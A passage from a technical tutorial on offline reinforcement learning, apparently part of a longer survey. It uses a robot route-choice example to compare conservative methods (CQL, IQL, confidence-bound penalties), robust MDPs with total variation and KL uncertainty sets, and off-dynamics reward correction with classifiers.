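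The ratio π(a)/μ(a) does not depend on the number of records, so CQL with the same α would apply the same penalties if the log had a thousand times as many trips in the same proportions. Yeom, Jo and colleagues (2024), in *Exclusively Penalized Q-learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, show the consequence on a simulated pendulum. They gave CQL data spread evenly over all possible actions and a policy concentrated near the middle of the range. The data covered every action the policy took, but CQL still substantially underestimated the values of those actions, with larger errors as α increased. Their method scales down the penalty when the policy's actions are common enough in the log, and they lower that threshold as the dataset grows.

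### Learning values from recorded actions only

BCQ still evaluates its Q-network on actions produced by its generator, and CQL does so on every action in its log-sum-exp term. *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning* (Kostrikov, Nair and Levine, 2021) avoids evaluating unrecorded actions altogether. The easy way to do this is to average over the recorded actions, but that gives the value of the behaviour policy and makes stitching unreliable.

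Suppose 100 recorded trips passed through the hall, and only one turned towards the dock. The average value of the hall is then 0.1, which is discounted to 0.09 in the lobby. If the robot can get a prize of 1 for stopping in the lobby, it will stop there and never set out for the dock, although the path to the dock is worth 9.

Implicit Q-learning (IQL) replaces the average with an *expectile*, which lies between the average and the maximum. It trains a separate value V(s) for each state by minimising

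average over the log of |τ − 1(u < 0)| × u², where u = Q(s,a) − V(s)

The indicator 1(u < 0) equals 1 when the recorded action is worth less than V(s), and 0 otherwise. With τ = 0.9, actions worth more than V(s) get a weight of 0.9 and those worth less get 0.1, so V(s) moves towards the values of the better actions. At τ = 0.5, V(s) is the ordinary average of the recorded actions' values, and as τ approaches 1, it approaches the value of the best recorded action.

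If half the trips through the hall had turned towards the dock, τ = 0.9 would give the hall a value of 9. With only one trip in 100, the effect of τ is easier to see:

| τ | Value of the hall | Value of heading there from the lobby | Better than the prize of 1? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.09 | No |
| 0.9 | 0.83 | 0.75 | No |
| 0.95 | 1.61 | 1.45 | Yes |
| 0.99 | 5.00 | 4.50 | Yes |

Learning from rare good actions therefore requires a high τ, but a high τ also makes the optimisation harder, so the designer has to compromise.

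IQL then fits Q(s,a) to r + γV(s′) with an ordinary squared error, which averages over the good and bad outcomes of each action. Because the expectile is applied in a separate step, it favours good actions rather than lucky outcomes. If the log held 100 attempts at the stairs, IQL would value an attempt at about 3. An expectile applied directly to the outcomes would give a higher value, because it would put more weight on the lucky climbs.

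Finally, IQL extracts a policy by weighted cloning. It maximises the average over the log of

exp( β(Q(s,a) − V(s)) ) × log π(a|s)

The difference Q − V is the *advantage* of an action over the value of its state. At β = 0 the method is plain behaviour cloning, and a larger β concentrates the policy on actions with high advantages.

Kostrikov and colleagues compared IQL with a "one-step" method that learns the behaviour policy's values and improves on them once. In a small U-shaped maze, they trained on one optimal trajectory and 99 random ones, and a quarter of all moves sent the agent to a random place. Far from the goal, the one-step values fell to almost zero, while IQL's values stayed close to the optimal ones. Across six AntMaze datasets, IQL scored 378 out of a possible 600, CQL 304 and the one-step method 125. On nine simulated walking and running datasets, the three methods scored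 within 2% of one another. Those datasets contain many nearly optimal trajectories, so stitching adds little.

Evaluating only the actions in the data does not protect against an action that was tried just once. On the junction log with τ = 0.9, the stairs have the highest advantage. With β = 3, the extracted policy takes them on about 4% of trips, up from 0.8% in the data. With β = 10, the formula gives about 60%.

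### Penalties that depend on the number of records

The junction needs a penalty that depends on how often someone has tried each route. In *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning*, Rashidinejad and colleagues analyse such a rule, which ranks actions by a *lower confidence bound*. For a problem with one decision it selects

â = the action that maximises r̂(a) − b(a)

where r̂(a) is the average recorded reward and b(a) is a penalty proportional to 1/√n for an action with n records. They also prove that the plain average can fail on nearly expert data. For any log of at least 500 records, some problem exists where the best action makes up over 90% of the data and choosing the highest average still loses a substantial amount in expectation. A few rarely tried alternatives are enough, because one of them is likely to look excellent by chance.

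A penalty of 4/√n at the junction gives the following values, shown with those from CQL:

| Route | Records | Average in the log | After subtracting 4/√n | CQL with α = 1 | True value in the source | True value in the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ledge | 100 | 9.5 | 9.1 | 9.4 | 9.5 | 6.0 |
| Long way | 25 | 7.0 | 6.2 | 7.4 | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| Stairs | 1 | 10.0 | 6.0 | 6.3 | 3.0 | 3.0 |

The stairs have the highest score without a penalty, at 10, but adding the penalty puts the ledge first with 9.1. Any penalty above about 0.56/√n also leads to choosing the ledge.

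To see why the rule works, suppose each penalty b(a) is large enough that the average for action a is within b(a) of the true value r(a), and let a* be the best action.

1. The true value of the chosen action is at least its lower bound: r(â) ≥ r̂(â) − b(â).
2. The rule chose the highest lower bound, so r̂(â) − b(â) ≥ r̂(a*) − b(a*).
3. The best action's average is at most b(a*) too low, so r̂(a*) − b(a*) ≥ r(a*) − 2b(a*).

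The loss is therefore at most 2b(a*). This bound depends on how many records the best action has, and poor coverage of bad actions does no harm. If the log has N records, the best action has about N/C* of them, where C* is the coverage coefficient from the first section. The loss is of order √(C*/N), apart from a logarithmic factor.

The argument requires each penalty to be at least as large as the error it covers. A penalty of 4/√n is too small for the stairs, where the average is 7 too high and the penalty is only 4. For rewards between 0 and 10, a standard inequality gives a penalty of about 14.3/√n for 90% confidence across the three routes. The lower bounds are then 8.1 for the ledge, 4.1 for the long way and −4.3 for the stairs. The ledge still has the highest bound, and the theory now guarantees that it is within 2.9 of the best route in the source building.

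For longer tasks, the same penalty goes into every Bellman update:

Q(s,a) ← r̂(s,a) − b(s,a) + γ × (average of V(s′) over the recorded next states)

V(s′) is the highest penalised value available in s′. Bootstrapping now works in the designer's favour, because a poorly recorded state also lowers the value of the actions that lead to it. With |S| states and H = 1/(1−γ), Rashidinejad and colleagues prove that

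expected regret is at most of order √( |S| C* H⁵ / N )

Halving this bound takes four times as much data, and doubling C* doubles the number of records needed for the same bound. When the data come almost entirely from the expert, so that C* is within about 1/N of 1, the bound improves to order |S|H⁴/N, which falls as quickly with N as the error of cloning. The powers of H come partly from the method of proof. In their comparison of offline RL with cloning, Kumar, Hong and colleagues use a penalty based on the variance of outcomes and get a leading term of √(|S|C*H/N) for tasks whose total reward is at most 1.

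Counting works only if states repeat, and a robot with continuous joint angles almost never visits exactly the same state twice. Practical systems therefore use approximations such as BCQ, TD3+BC, CQL and IQL, whose guarantees are weaker with neural networks.

### Later improvements and the difficulty of tuning

These four methods date from 2018 to 2021, and much later work builds on them directly. *Revisiting the Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) adds design choices from later papers to TD3+BC, producing a stronger method called ReBRAC. *Test-time Offline Reinforcement Learning on Goal-related Experience* (2025) learns values with IQL and describes extracting a policy from them with either IQL's weighted cloning or an objective in the style of TD3+BC. *From Suboptimal to Optimal* (2026) uses IQL's advantage estimates to guide a flow policy that generates an action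 in one step.

*Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Oh, 2026) is the most direct recent improvement on conservative value estimates. CQL bootstraps after a single step, whereas Kim and Oh's method also uses the rewards recorded over several further steps and mixes targets of different lengths, with weights set by a number λ between 0 and 1. Its targets rely less on uncertain estimates and stay closer to the value of the behaviour policy, so the method needs less added pessimism. Kim and Oh prove that the learned policy performs at least as well as the behaviour policy and close to the optimum. On D4RL, their method consistently beat methods that bootstrap after one step.

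A high λ can undervalue a stitched path. In the maze, the one-step target for leaving the lobby is 9, but the recorded trip from there ended in the storeroom and earned 0. The mixed target is therefore 9(1 − λ), so at λ = 0.5 the stitched path appears to be worth only 4.5.

All these methods have settings that someone with only logged data cannot tune by trying out policies. In *Improving and Benchmarking Offline Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2023), five separate changes to IQL each lowered its total score by 14% to 17%. These included a different learning rate, too high an expectile and unscaled rewards. Fujimoto and Gu found large drops in CQL's performance when they removed apparently minor implementation details.

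Fujimoto and Gu also found that a trained offline policy could do well on average but badly in particular episodes, and that its performance could change a lot between nearby points in training. Policies trained online with TD3 were much steadier. Randomness in the policy cannot explain the variation, because a trained TD3+BC policy always takes the same action in the same state. They suspect that the offline policies generalise poorly to states missing from the data. In driving or robotic surgery, a policy that failed in one episode in ten would be unsafe even if its average performance were good.

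### More data from the wrong building

The main objection to conservative offline RL is that its penalties account for having too few records but not for records from a different environment. The penalties shrink as records accumulate. If the average for the ledge stays at 9.5, the lower bound rises from 9.1 with 100 ledge trips to 9.46 with 10,000 and 9.496 with a million. The ledge is still worth only 6.0 in the target building, so more data increase the statistical confidence placed in a route that earns 1.0 less per trip than the long way.

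In the BCQ paper, Fujimoto and colleagues prove that Q-learning on a fixed log converges to the optimal values for an environment whose transition probabilities are the frequencies recorded in the log. These values are correct for a policy, whatever the rewards, only if the recorded frequencies match the real transition probabilities wherever that policy goes. They were concerned with small samples from the right environment, where the frequencies approach the real probabilities as data accumulate. Frequencies recorded in the source building approach the source building's probabilities, so more data will not remove the error on the ledge.

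More pessimism of the same kind does not help. The ledge has both a higher average and more records than the long way, so its lower bound stays higher under a penalty of c/√n, however large c is. A very large α in CQL pulls the policy towards the behaviour policy, which took the ledge on 79% of trips. Constraining the policy to familiar actions also favours the ledge, because it is the most common route in the log.

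This objection largely doesn't apply to a company that records its robots in the building where they will work, at least until wear makes the floors more slippery. Anyone else has to use information from outside the source log to decide how much to allow for a slicker ledge. Methods based on double pessimism, for example, subtract a second penalty for the mismatch between environments, but someone still has to decide how large that mismatch could be.

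## The case for planning against the worst plausible environment

Robust reinforcement learning begins with a limit on how different the target environment could be. The robot's designers cannot tell from their log how slick the ledge is in the new building, but they may know enough about its floors to expect slips on at most 40% of trips. A robust method considers every building within this limit and looks for the policy that earns the most in the worst of them. In the worst case the ledge earns 6.0 per trip, so the long way, which always earns 7, is better.

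Satia and Lave studied decision processes with uncertain transition probabilities in 1973. In 2005, two papers, one by Iyengar and one by Nilim and El Ghaoui, set out the framework that most researchers now use. Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez quote Iyengar's aim of making the best policy less sensitive to ambiguity in the transition probabilities.

### The max-min objective

A *robust Markov decision process* replaces the single transition function P of an ordinary Markov decision process with an uncertainty set 𝒫 of transition functions. The aim is to find the policy with the highest worst-case value. The maximum over policies is outside the minimum over environments because the designers must choose a policy before they know which environment it will face. If the target environment belongs to 𝒫, the policy's expected return there is at least its worst-case value.

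Most papers centre the set on the source environment. Let P°(·|s,a) be the source's distribution of next states after action a in state s. The set for that state and action contains every distribution P with

D(P, P°(·|s,a)) ≤ ρ

where D is a measure of distance and ρ is the radius. Panaganti, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Offline Data*, use the *total variation distance*, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of probabilities. It equals the amount of probability one would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. Raising the ledge's slip rate from 5% to 40% moves 0.35 from "arrived" to "fallen", so the distance is 0.35.

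### A separate worst case for each state and action

An uncertainty set is *rectangular* if it allows every combination of these local changes. The worst distribution for one state and action then places no restriction on the worst distribution for another. This makes it possible to find the worst case one step at a time, with the robust Bellman operator:

(TQ)(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ × min over P in 𝒫(s,a) of the average of max over b of Q(s′,b), with s′ drawn from P

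The update T differs from the ordinary Bellman update only in the minimum over P. Each application of T multiplies the gap between any two value estimates by at most γ, so repeated updates converge to a single value function. The best robust policy takes the action with the highest resulting value in each state.

Without rectangularity, even finding the worst-case return of a fixed policy can be intractable. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) proves this using a network of states in which only one state gives a reward. The worst environment keeps the process away from that state for as long as possible. If a constraint links the transition probabilities of all the states, the longest possible absence is a round trip that visits every other state exactly once, when such a trip exists. Deciding whether it exists is the Hamiltonian cycle problem, which is NP-hard.

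Rectangularity removes this difficulty because it turns the search for the worst case into an ordinary decision process, in which an imagined *adversary* chooses the transition probabilities in each state to minimise the robot's return.

### Finding the worst case with source data

The robust update calls for averages in environments that nobody has recorded. For total variation sets, a formula called the *dual form* replaces the minimum over environments with a search for one number, η, and needs only averages from the source. Huang, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Actor–Critic Learning under Transport and Divergence Uncertainty*, write it as

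worst-case average of V = max over η of { average of min(V(s′), η) under P° − ρ(η − V_min) }

where V_min is the lowest value of any state.

For any η above V_min, capping the values at η cannot raise their average. The capped values lie between V_min and η, so moving probability ρ can lower their average by at most ρ(η − V_min). The expression in braces is therefore a lower bound on the average in every environment in the set. The best η makes the bound exact, and the worst case moves probability ρ from the best outcomes to the worst state.

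On the ledge, V is 10 for arriving and 0 for falling. With ρ = 0.35:

| η | Capped average in the source | ρη | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.75 | 1.75 | 3.0 |
| 10 | 9.5 | 3.5 | 6.0 |
| 12 | 9.5 | 4.2 | 5.3 |

The maximum is 6.0, at η = 10, which matches the direct calculation of 10 × (0.95 − 0.35). The 9.5 (10 × 0.95) comes from the 100 ledge trips in the log, and the designers supply the 0.35.

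*Distributionally Robust Model Predictive Control with Total Variation Distance* (2022) expresses the same worst case through *conditional value at risk* (CVaR), the average over a chosen worst share of outcomes. The worst-case value is ρ times the worst possible value plus 1 − ρ times the average of the worst 1 − ρ of outcomes. The worst 65% of ledge trips in the source average about 9.23, and 0.65 × 9.23 is again 6.0.

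### Robust Fitted Q-Iteration

A robot with continuous joint angles has too many states for a separate search for η in each one. The method of Panaganti and colleagues, Robust Fitted Q-Iteration (RFQI), trains a function g(s,a) that supplies a suitable η for every state and action. It needs only a log of states, actions, rewards and next states from the source environment, and works as follows:

1. Set the initial estimate Q₀ to zero everywhere.
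2. For each record, compute the value of the next state under the current estimate, V(s′) = max over b of Q(s′,b).
3. Fit g by maximising the average over the log of min(V(s′), g(s,a)) − ρg(s,a).
4. Fit a new Q by least squares to the targets r + γ[ min(V(s′), g(s,a)) − ρg(s,a) ].
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a total of K times, then take the action with the highest Q in each state.

Steps 3 and 4 leave out V_min because Panaganti and colleagues assume a *fail state*, which gives zero reward and which the robot can never leave in any environment in the set. Since rewards are never negative, its value of 0 is the lowest possible. They give the example of a robot that has collapsed and cannot get up. The "fallen" state at the junction also qualifies. The assumption suits a car less well if a crash can keep causing damage that the reward should count.

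The fail state has a surprising consequence when the source environment is deterministic. If an action always leads to the same next state, the worst case moves probability ρ from there to the fail state, and the robust target is

r + γ(1 − ρ)V(s′)

This is the ordinary target with a smaller discount factor. With γ = 0.99 and ρ = 0.1, the discount factor falls to 0.891, which shortens the effective horizon from 100 steps to about nine. This kind of robustness makes the policy short-sighted, whichever physical change the designers wanted to guard against.

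Panaganti and colleagues, who also tested RFQI on simulated robots with altered physics, prove a bound on its error. Let the robust regret be the best achievable worst-case value minus that of the learned policy. With rewards between 0 and 1, N records and probability at least 1 − 2δ,

robust regret ≤ γᴷ/(1−γ)² + √C(√(6ε_c) + γε_dual)/(1−γ)² + [16/(ρ(1−γ)³)] × √(18C log(2|F||G|/δ)/N)

The first term is the error from stopping after K rounds. In the second, ε_c and ε_dual measure how well the chosen function classes can represent the robust values and the best g. The last term is the error from limited data, where |F| and |G| are the numbers of candidate functions for Q and g.

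The constant C is a stricter measure of coverage than C* because it accounts for every policy, not only the best one. Its square root is the all-policy coefficient from the first section, which is 126 at the junction.

Halving ρ quadruples the number of records needed to keep the last term the same. This 1/ρ² factor is odd, since a smaller radius brings the problem closer to ordinary offline RL, which has no such factor. It arises because Panaganti and colleagues allow g to range up to 2/(ρ(1−γ)). In the dual form of Huang and colleagues, by contrast, η never has to exceed the largest possible return. *Sample Complexity of Offline Distributionally Robust Linear Markov Decision Processes* (Wang, Shi and Chi, 2024) proves a bound for another method with total variation sets in which the required number of trajectories does not grow as ρ shrinks.

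The constants also make the RFQI bound useless for deciding how much data to collect. With ρ = 0.1, γ = 0.9, a logarithm equal to 20 and an unrealistically good C of 1, the last term needs about 92 billion records to fall below 10, the largest possible return.

### The shape of the set

The long way came out ahead because the designers allowed only the ledge to change. If they do not know which route has become more dangerous, they might apply the same radius to all of them, so that every route may fail with extra probability ρ. The worst-case values are then

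ledge: 10 × (0.95 − ρ)
long way: 7 × (1 − ρ)

At ρ = 0.35 the ledge is still worth 6.0, but the long way is worth 4.55. The ledge is worth more until ρ = 5/6, where both routes are worth about 1.17. A designer who responds to doubt by increasing the radius would have to allow for failure on at least five trips in six before the robust policy switched to the long way.

The measure of distance matters too. Another common choice is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the sum of P log(P/P°) over the possible next states. It is infinite if P gives any probability to an outcome that never happens under P°, so a KL set can make recorded outcomes more or less frequent but cannot add new ones. With a KL radius of 0.556 for every route, the ledge's worst slip rate is 40% and its value is 6.0, as before. The long way never failed in the log, so its estimated worst case remains 7 at any radius. This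 is better than the ledge's worst case once the radius exceeds about 0.32.

The KL set gives the right choice here because it rules out any failure on the long way after 25 recorded trips without one. If the new building had a locked door on that route, the KL set would not include that building. Total variation sets do allow for unrecorded outcomes, but the log may then contain little information about what to do after them. *ORVIT* (2025) uses KL and related sets because states that are rare in the source may become critical in the target.

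### Double pessimism

These comparisons left out the stairs, with their average of 10 from one lucky trip. A method that protects only against changes in the environment still chooses them. It does so even if every route may fail more often, because their worst-case value is then 10 × (1 − ρ), above both alternatives for any ρ below 1.Subtracting the last section's penalty for scarce data, 4/√n for a route with n records, gives:

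| Allowed change from the source | Ledge | Long way | Stairs | Best route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.1 | 6.2 | 6.0 | Ledge |
| Ledge may slip 0.35 more often | 5.6 | 6.2 | 6.0 | Long way |
| Every route may fail 0.35 more often | 5.6 | 3.75 | 2.5 | Ledge |
| Every route within a KL radius of 0.556 | 5.6 | 6.2 | 6.0 | Long way |

Only the penalty and a suitable set together lead to the long way, the best route in the target building. Its margin over the stairs is small, and the result depends on the size of the penalty. With a penalty of c/√n and a change only to the ledge, the method chooses the long way only if c is between 3.75 and 10. The standard inequality that gave c = 14.3 for 90% confidence would give 4.6 for the ledge and 4.1 for the long way. At 90% confidence, the method would need 35 recorded trips by the long way, instead of 25, before choosing it.

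*Double Pessimism is Provably Efficient for Distributionally Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* turns this combination into a general method. It first fits a model of the source environment to the log and collects all the models that explain the data almost as well. It then gives each policy the score

min over every plausible source model P of [ min over every environment P̃ in the uncertainty set around P of the return under P̃ ]

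and selects the policy with the highest score. The outer minimum deals with scarce data. For the stairs, the plausible models include many with a low success rate, because one success is compatible with most rates. The inner minimum deals with the change of building. As data accumulate, the collection of plausible models shrinks towards the true source environment, but the uncertainty set around each model keeps its size.

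The guarantee requires less of the log than RFQI's does. The data must cover the states and actions that the best robust policy would visit, but they must do so for every environment in the uncertainty set. The measure of this *robust partial coverage* is

the largest value, over every P in the set, of the average over the data of ( d_P(s,a) / μ(s,a) )²

where μ is the share of the data and d_P is the share of its time that the best robust policy spends on the pair in environment P. (In tasks with several steps, one also takes the largest value over the steps.) For the long way this gives 126/25, or about 5, the same as C* in the target building, because a single decision leaves no later states for the environment to change.

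Longer tasks are more demanding. If the robot could get up after a fall, a policy that used the ledge in the slicker building would need to recover from a fall on 40% of trips. Only 5 of the 126 recorded trips include a fall, which is about a tenth of that rate. A log can therefore cover a policy well in the source environment but poorly in the target.

The resulting regret bound is proportional to the square root of the robust coverage coefficient and falls as 1/√n, where n is the number of trajectories. It includes a factor of 1/ρ for KL sets but not for total variation sets.

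The algorithm in *Distributionally Robust Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Near-Optimal Sample Complexity* is a more direct counterpart of the junction calculation. It uses KL sets and subtracts a data-dependent penalty from each robust Bellman update. It needs more records as the rarest transition under the best robust policy becomes rarer, and a matching lower bound shows that no algorithm can avoid this for some large radii. A KL adversary can make a rare event common, so the designers need many records to learn how often it happens.

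### The cost of caution

A policy chosen for the worst case can do badly everywhere else. If the ledge in the target building is no slicker than in the source, the robot loses 2.5 per trip by taking the long way. If the ledge is as slick as the designers feared, the long way gains only 1.0. If these were the only two possibilities, the designers would expect the long way to do better on average only if they thought the slick ledge at least 71% likely. The max-min objective does not depend on this probability, because it counts every environment in the set as a possible worst case, however unlikely.

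One reply is that someone may reasonably accept a lower average to avoid a bad outcome, especially if a slip damages the robot. Another is to soften the objective. *Robust Policy Learning over Multiple Uncertainty Sets* (2022) uses CVaR to maximise the average return over the worst share α of environments, instead of the return in the single worst one. If every increase in the slip rate between 0 and 0.35 is equally likely, the ledge's value ranges evenly from 6.0 to 9.5. Its average is about 6.2 over the worst tenth of buildings and 7.75 over all of them. The long way is the better choice if α is below 57%. Designers can choose how cautious to be by setting α, but they need a probability for each environment as well as a limit.

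### Where the radius comes from

The source log alone is not enough to determine the right radius ρ. Suppose one target building has the same floor as the source and another has a slicker floor. The source log is identical in both cases, so any rule that computes ρ from the log alone gives the same radius for both, even though the slicker floor requires a larger one. Huang and colleagues therefore treat the radius as a model parameter, separate from the statistical error in estimating the source.

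Some recent methods compute uncertainty sets from data, but they use them to guard against the statistical error that comes from limited data. *Epistemic Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) draws samples of the possible action values and builds a set around them, for instance an ellipsoid that covers a chosen share of the samples. *Robust Regularized Policy Iteration under Transition Uncertainty* (2026) optimises against the worst of several plausible learned models, which discourages actions whose long-term results depend heavily on errors in the model. With enough data from the source environment, the sets in both methods should close in on that environment, even if the target environment is different, for example because its floor is more slippery.

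Grand-Clément shows that if a random procedure produces a set that contains the true environment with probability 95%, then with at least that probability the robust policy's return in the true environment is no lower than its worst-case value over that set. The radius therefore has to be large enough for the set to contain the true environment with the desired probability. Statistical theory can supply a procedure that does this for sampling error, but to account for a change of building, the designers need evidence about how buildings differ.

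Records of earlier changes can provide some evidence for choosing the radius. *Learning Predictive Ambiguity Sets for Decision-Focused Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026), which studies robust optimisation outside reinforcement learning, sets the radius near a high quantile of past prediction errors. A company that had already moved its robots between ten buildings could measure how much the slip rate changed each time and choose a radius that covered most of those changes. This works only if the next move resembles the earlier ones, and even a small sample from the target building would be more direct evidence.

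The designers may not need an exact radius. The long way beats the ledge whenever the ledge's slip rate in the target could exceed 30%, so they only have to judge whether a rate above 30% is realistic. An engineer who knows the flooring may be able to judge that more confidently than a total variation distance. Tasks with thousands of states rarely have such a simple threshold, but designers can still train policies for several radii and see where their behaviour changes.

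### More realistic adversaries

Rectangular sets make the calculations possible by including environments that could not exist. Suppose exactly one of a building's two corridors is blocked, and the designers don't know which. A set that treats each action separately also contains the building with both corridors blocked, so every policy has a worst-case value of zero. In the two possible buildings, a robot that chooses at random gets through on half its trips, while one that remembers its first trip gets through on all the later ones. Grand-Clément uses an example with this structure to show that the best policy for a general uncertainty set may need memory. RFQI's policy depends only on the present state, so a robot following it would not learn from the first blocked corridor.

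Separate worst cases for every state and action can make policies too conservative, and *Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs* (2026) describes two looser conditions that researchers have proposed for this reason. An *s-rectangular* set still treats states separately but can link the actions available in the same state. Suppose that, at the junction, the extra failure probabilities of the ledge and the long way can add up to at most 0.35. Always taking the ledge has a worst-case value of 6.0, and always taking the long way has one of 4.55. A robot that randomly takes the ledge on 41% of trips and the long way on the rest has a worst-case average of about 6.6, because no single change to the environment can make both routes as bad as they could be separately. The benefit depends on this randomness, which Grand-Clément notes can be hard to explain to practitioners, for example when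 the actions are medical treatments.

The other condition, *r-rectangularity*, links states and actions that share features. Wang and colleagues use a closely related structure in which every transition is a mixture of d basic distributions, and the uncertainty set changes those distributions instead of changing each transition separately. If one distribution describes what happens on wet tile, changing it can make all the wet tile in the building slicker at once. The number of trajectories their method needs depends on d rather than the number of states, but someone has to know the right features in advance.

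A limit on the total change across all states would often be even more realistic, since a building is unlikely to be at its worst in every state. But *Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular Lp Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) explains that under such a limit, the robust Bellman update loses the shrinking property that makes it converge. *Policy Gradient for Continuous-Time Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) suggests that its regret guarantee could extend to the non-rectangular sets this limit produces, with an extra factor that would depend on how far the set is from a rectangular one.

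CVaR can limit the total change along a single trajectory. *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making* (2015) proves that, for costs, CVaR (the average over the worst share α of trajectories) equals the worst-case expected cost when an adversary can change probabilities only by a limited total amount over the whole trajectory. With α = 1/8, the adversary may multiply the probability of a bad event by eight once, or by two at each of three steps, but not by eight at every step. The ledge shows the equivalence for a single step. The worst 12.5% of source trips include the 5% that slip, so they earn 6.0 on average, the same as the ledge earns when slips become eight times as common.

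Other researchers replace the hard limit on distance with a penalty. *Policy Regularized Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes with Linear Function Approximation* (Gu, He and colleagues, 2025) studies this *regularised* robust process alongside the usual kind. The adversary may choose any transition probabilities, but the objective adds σ times their distance from the source to the return. A large σ therefore discourages the adversary from making big changes. The paper's algorithm needs practice in the source environment, but Tang and colleagues developed an offline method for regularised processes in 2025.

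With total variation distance, the adversary in the regularised problem moves probability to the fail state only from outcomes worth more than σ, so the worst-case value is the source average with every outcome capped at σ. With σ = 6, the ledge is worth 0.95 × 6 = 5.7 and the long way 6. The long way has the higher worst-case value for any σ below about 7.4, even though the charge is the same for every route. The designers no longer need to search for η, but they must choose σ, and the source log is no more useful for choosing σ than for choosing ρ.

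## The case for correcting the data with a small sample from the target

Ten trips along the ledge in the target building would give the designers information that no number of source trips could, but robust methods don't use it. *Localized Dynamics-Aware Domain Adaptation for Off-Dynamics Offline Reinforcement Learning* argues that robust decision processes tend to be too cautious because they assume no target data is available. With even a small target sample, one can estimate how the environments differ and correct for that difference alone.

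Researchers call this problem *off-dynamics offline RL*. The aim is to find the policy with the highest return in the target, using a large log from the source and a small one from the target, without practising in either. The two environments differ only in their transition probabilities. A typical benchmark supplies a million source transitions and 5,000 target transitions. For a robot that acts ten times a second, that is about 28 hours of operation in the source building and just over eight minutes in the target building.

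Pooling the two logs does not work well, because the source records far outnumber the target records. Suppose the robot slips on 4 of its 10 ledge trips in the target. Adding the 100 source trips gives 9 slips in 110, so the ledge still seems to be worth 9.18.

### Estimating the difference with two classifiers

Eysenbach, Chaudhari and colleagues (2020), in *Off-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning*, correct the rewards instead. Their method, DARC, lowers the reward for source transitions that would be unlikely in the target. It needs the ratio of the target's transition probability P_T to the source's, P_S, but it does not model either one. It trains two classifiers to guess which environment a record came from. One sees the state, the action and the next state, and the other sees only the state and the action. By Bayes' rule, their odds are related as follows:

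P(target|s,a,s′) / P(source|s,a,s′) = [ P_T(s′|s,a) / P_S(s′|s,a) ] × [ P(target|s,a) / P(source|s,a) ]

Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the correction:

Δ(s,a,s′) = log [ P_T(s′|s,a) / P_S(s′|s,a) ] = (log-odds from the first classifier) − (log-odds from the second)

On the ledge, we can use counts instead of the classifiers. The log has 10 target trips for every 100 source trips, so the odds that a ledge record came from the target are 0.1 before we consider the outcome.

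| Outcome on the ledge | Source trips | Target trips | Odds of target | Odds divided by 0.1 | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arrived | 95 | 6 | 0.063 | 0.63 | −0.46 |
| Slipped | 5 | 4 | 0.80 | 8.0 | +2.08 |

The fifth column matches the true ratios, 0.60/0.95 and 0.40/0.05. Without the second classifier, both corrections would be negative only because the source log is larger. Eysenbach and colleagues found that DARC did considerably worse when they removed this classifier.

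The reason for adding Δ to the reward comes from treating control as a matching problem. Imagine an ideal distribution of trajectories in the target, in which a trajectory's probability is proportional to its probability under the target's dynamics times the exponential of its return. The policy produces its own distribution of trajectories in the source. Minimising the KL divergence from the policy's distribution to the ideal one is the same as maximising

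the average over source trajectories of Σₜ [ r + Δ(s,a,s′) − log π(a|s) ]

The last term is a bonus for randomness, which the junction calculations below omit. If the dynamics are the same, Δ is zero and the reward doesn't change.

DARC trains in the source and also collects new target experience as it learns, about one transition for every ten from the source. *DARA* (Liu, Zhang and Wang, 2022) adapts it to fixed logs. It trains the classifiers on the two logs and replaces each source reward r with r + ηΔ, where η sets the weight of the correction. It then gives both logs to an ordinary offline method such as BCQ or CQL. (The paper inverts the ratio and subtracts it, which is equivalent.)

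The correction does not require rewards in the target log. Liu and colleagues could not compute rewards for their four-legged robot in the real world because it could not measure its own position there. They used 30,000 real steps to train the classifiers and then learned a policy from corrected simulator data alone.

With the correction, a policy trained in the source can also learn a safety rule from the target. Eysenbach and colleagues trained a simulated humanoid with a reward of zero everywhere. Each episode in the source lasted 300 steps even if the humanoid fell, but a fall ended the episode in the target. The corrected reward therefore penalised transitions after a fall, which could not occur in the target, and the humanoid learned to stay upright for nearly the whole episode.

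### Too small a correction for the ledge

At the junction the correction has the right sign but is much too weak. Its average over source trips is minus the KL divergence from the target's outcomes to the source's:

0.95 × (−0.46) + 0.05 × 2.08 ≈ −0.33

With a weight of η = 1, the ledge's estimated value falls from 9.5 to 9.17, although its true value in the target is 6.0. The long way stays at 7, so the ledge ranks above it until η exceeds 2.5/0.33, or about 7.5.

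The problem is in the objective, and more accurate classifiers would not help because this calculation already uses the true probabilities. Eysenbach and colleagues show that the corrected return is a lower bound on the logarithm of the target's average of exp(return), which depends heavily on the best outcomes. For the ledge, this equals log(0.6e¹⁰ + 0.4), or about 9.49, so even an exact version of the objective would score the ledge above the long way.

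They also prove that DARC's policy is close to optimal in the target, provided that the best target policy earns about as much in the source. The long way meets this condition. But the guarantee allows a loss of up to 4R√(ε/2), where R is the largest possible return and ε is the KL divergence that the policy incurs. With R = 10 and ε = 0.33, that is a loss of about 16, which exceeds the largest possible return.

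The obvious remedy is a larger weight than any Liu and colleagues tested. They used η = 0.1 for every simulated task and 0.01 for the real robot, and the largest value they tested was 0.5. The necessary weight depends on the units of reward, but even if rewards at the junction ranged from 0 to 1 instead of 0 to 10, it would be 0.75. In the original units, the necessary weight would also give a slip a corrected reward of about 15.6 and an arrival only 6.5, so a method that copied the records with the highest rewards would copy the slips.

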